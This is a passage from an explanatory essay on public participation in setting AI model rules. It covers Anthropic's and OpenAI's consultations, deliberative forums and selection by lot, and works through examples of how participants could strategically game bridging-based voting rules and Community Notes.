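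The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that people across the political spectrum would accept. Its American participants produced guidelines that each had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who strongly opposed restricting which questions an AI assistant could answer, and majority voting overrode them.

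After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's later study on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries took part. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI's account doesn't mention pay.

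A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To address the largest gaps, OpenAI had a researcher read the feedback and draft changes. It also had a model draft changes and test which ones brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

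### Newer forums

More recent processes place greater emphasis on discussion. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* mentions two forums that brought together 1,500 people from six countries to talk about chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user). The table lists three processes from 2025.

| Process | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-Wide Forum, November | 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents |
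| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October | 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's rules for algorithms that make decisions about consumers |
| Swiss citizens' assembly | Residents of French-speaking Switzerland | Proposals on AI for political authorities and the public |

All three were advisory. The first was a joint project of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). Stanford (2026) announced another forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

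### Selection by lot

Drawing participants by lot from an official list protects against organised groups and false accounts. According to the EPFL AI Center, the Swiss assembly started from 7,000 randomly selected entries supplied by the Federal Statistical Office.

The protection weakens when people can decline. Suppose 1 percent of the population belongs to an organised group, and half of its members would accept an invitation, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Of 7,000 people invited, about 35 members and 347 others accept, so the group makes up 9 percent of the volunteers. Organisers often make a second draw to balance age, gender and region, but this doesn't reduce the group's share if its members resemble other people in those respects. Paying everyone who attends may help by persuading more of the others to come.

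Anthropic's process recruited people registered with a survey company rather than holding a lottery of the whole population. An activist could have registered, but would have had to do so before hearing of the project. The screening questions also hid the project's subject by listing generative AI alongside the economy, TikTok and other topics, and asking which ones people had recently discussed and read about. Applicants had little reason to lie because they didn't know which answer would get them in. But the questions excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, some of whom will still be affected by it.

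Online recruitment can also distort the sample without any organised effort. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to support what AI models did.

### Deliberation

In a discussion, participants have to give reasons that others can question. The pharmacist in the earlier example can't expect much sympathy for lost business, but can claim that the chatbot's doses are unreliable. Deliberation therefore works better against selfish demands that have no respectable justification than against those that have one. Organisers can improve it by inviting independent experts who know the evidence.

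A secret final vote protects members from group pressure, but it also lets them argue for one thing and vote for another.

Anthropic's participants could reply to each other's statements only by voting or submitting their own, and Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future. OpenAI asked for written reasons but didn't have participants debate them. When a researcher proposed a change to the Model Spec, a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported it. This check could reveal that a researcher had misunderstood the rankings. It would be less likely to expose a dishonest participant, who could write a false explanation to match a false ranking.

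Deliberation is meant to change people's views, which makes dishonesty harder to detect. For the American exercise on Colorado's law, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the organisers compared participants with control groups. This can show that the deliberation changed opinions, but not whether people learned something, gave in to a persuasive speaker or had concealed their views at the start. Opinions also change without deliberation, and many of OpenAI's grant teams found that they shifted often, sometimes from day to day.

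### Rules that reward agreement across groups

A bridging rule favours statements that have support in opposed groups over those that are merely popular overall. In Anthropic's process, the score was the "group-aware consensus", which for two groups is

```
score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees
```

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Score |
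|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 100% | 40% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Statement Y | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

Statement X is slightly more popular, but Y has the higher score because most of group B rejects X. Anthropic's cutoff was 0.723. A statement could reach it with about 85 percent support in each group, or with unanimous support in one and 72.3 percent in the other.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". This description is too simple for a large minority that the software recognises as a group, since it can block a statement, but it is accurate for minorities spread across both groups. If the users harmed by calorie counts in the earlier example made up 1 percent of each group, and everyone else agreed with adding the counts, the score would be 0.98.

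If the organisers fixed the groups and the cutoff before the vote, people who judge each statement separately could not gain by misreporting their views. The rule would then be a case of voting by issues, discussed earlier, because an extra "agree" can never lower a statement's score.

In Anthropic's process, both the groups and the cutoff depended on the votes. The organisers stopped at 95 ideas, so there were limited places for statements. A participant could therefore help a favourite statement by voting against others they found acceptable.

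Manipulating the groups takes more effort. Polis maps people by how they voted and groups those who are close together. Some members of A can get into B by voting as B's members do on the statements that divide the two groups. Suppose A wants a statement that 95 percent of its own members and 70 percent of B's support. If 100 of the statement's supporters in A join B, support within B rises above 70 percent.

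| | Honest votes | 100 supporters from A join B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 665 of 700 agree | 565 of 600 agree |
| Group B | 210 of 300 agree | 310 of 400 agree |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The statement passes, although nobody has changed their vote on it. The false votes on other statements do little harm to A, because statements that divide the groups fail anyway. For example, a statement supported by 95 percent of B and 10 percent of A scores about 0.10, and the score rises only to 0.11 if all 100 infiltrators switch from opposing it to supporting it.

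In a single consultation, A's members would struggle to do this, because they would have to predict which statements will divide people. It is easier in a system that runs continuously, such as Community Notes on the social network X. Users there write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the model behind it, which in words is roughly

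```
rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's quality
         + (rater's position × note's slant) + noise
```

The software estimates all of these from the ratings. It attributes support to slant when the rater's political position can explain it, and selects a note only if the remaining quality is high enough.

In a simplified example with no baseline or differences in generosity, "helpful" counts as 1, "unhelpful" counts as 0, and each rater has a position of +1 or -1. If all 80 raters at +1 rate a note helpful and all 20 at -1 rate it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.8, but the model gives it a quality of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. A note that 80 percent of each side rates helpful has a quality of 0.8 and no slant. With a quality cutoff of 0.6, only the second note would appear.

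Now suppose 10 of the 80 supporters have spent months rating other notes as the opposite side would, so that the software puts them at -1. A third of the raters at -1 then rate the first note as helpful, so its quality rises to 0.67 and it appears. Building such a record takes time, and meanwhile these raters help notes they disagree with. *Aggregation* warns more generally that annotators may answer strategically if they believe certain patterns of answers will benefit them.

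### The company decides

The organisers' judgment also limits manipulation. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements in Anthropic's process, using criteria set in advance. The organisers removed duplicates and merged similar statements, so a group that submitted the same demand a hundred times would have got at most one statement, and other participants would still have had to agree with it. Anthropic admits that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better.

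OpenAI had even more control. It chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and reviewed the resulting proposals. If a group had distorted the rankings, its rule would still have had to fit the company's safety policy and product plans. But reviewers can reject a sincere proposal as easily as a manipulated one, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they wanted.

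Discretion can also give participants a reason to misreport. Suppose a model's bluntness is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, a participant wants 6, and the company usually moves halfway towards what the public requests. The participant's best chance of getting 6 is to ask for 8. Someone who expects the company to ignore the results has no such reason to lie, but also has little reason to answer carefully.

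Recent cases suggest that the public may have little say in the rules AI developers set for their models. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks external reviewers, of whom there were more than a dozen, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises Anthropic for leaving out the tens of millions of people who use the model. Landemore also advised OpenAI's grant programme, and writes that it never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support. Lawfare describes the rules of leading AI developers as the work of "a handful of employees" using opaque internal processes. OpenAI writes in *Our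 approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment.

Publishing the data makes this discretion easier to check. Anthropic released its participants' votes along with the code that processed them, and OpenAI released its participants' answers, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what each company did.

### Do participants have a reason to lie?

Neither Anthropic's study nor OpenAI's measured strategic behaviour or listed it among its limitations. Anthropic and its partner did find problems, but these look more like confusion or carelessness than strategy. Early trials without the screening questions attracted spam and off-topic statements, and the organisers later removed invalid participants from the data. The published votes can't show whether anyone voted strategically, because a strategic "disagree" looks the same as a sincere one.

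One view is that such processes don't need a truthfulness guarantee. Each participant is one of a thousand, the company may not follow their advice, and they gain nothing personally from most of the principles. Many people also feel they should answer honestly when asked for their opinion. In Anthropic's process, people mostly agreed with each other, and half the statements had an agreement score of 0.70 or more. Someone who agrees with most other participants has little to gain from misleading them. Charges or complicated rules could drive people away, and the problem they are meant to prevent may not exist.

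This argument is persuasive for the processes run so far, although individual votes mattered more than one would expect from the number of participants. The 38,252 votes average at most 139 for each of the 275 statements, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. If five members of one group had switched from "agree" to "disagree" on a statement just above the cutoff, its score would have dropped from about 0.72 to 0.66. The cutoff was close to the median score, so a small group may have been able to move many statements across it. But participants voted on an average of only about one statement in seven, so five people working together would rarely have seen the same one unless they voted for much longer than most.

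The opposing view is that participants will stop being honest once their decisions bind somebody and interested groups notice. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a process with much higher stakes, in which a randomly selected council of citizens would choose a small set of AI constitutions, and developers would have to adopt one of them to be eligible for US federal contracts. Random selection would stop a developer from placing its own people on the council. But the developer would have a strong financial reason to influence the members once they were selected, and campaign groups would have political reasons to do the same.

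Landemore proposes a global consultation through the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use, followed by online discussions and then citizens' assemblies. Landemore worries that participants in the opening stage may not be representative and that AI models may summarise their views badly. That stage also wouldn't select participants by lottery, so anyone able to run thousands of chatbot accounts could try to influence the draft. The result wouldn't be legally binding, but countries and companies would have a reason to influence it, because those that rejected it could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals for computing power.

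Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would give the public more influence than a company's consultation does, but no company could discard a manipulated result.

The case for relying on honesty therefore depends on the stakes being low, and reformers want to raise them. Nobody has yet tested how participants would behave if an AI company had to follow their decisions. Chatbot Arena is only a partial comparison, because researchers showed that people could rig its ranking but didn't document a real campaign. Organisers of a binding process could still draw members from an official register and fix the opinion groups and the cutoff before anyone votes, since these safeguards don't depend on goodwill.
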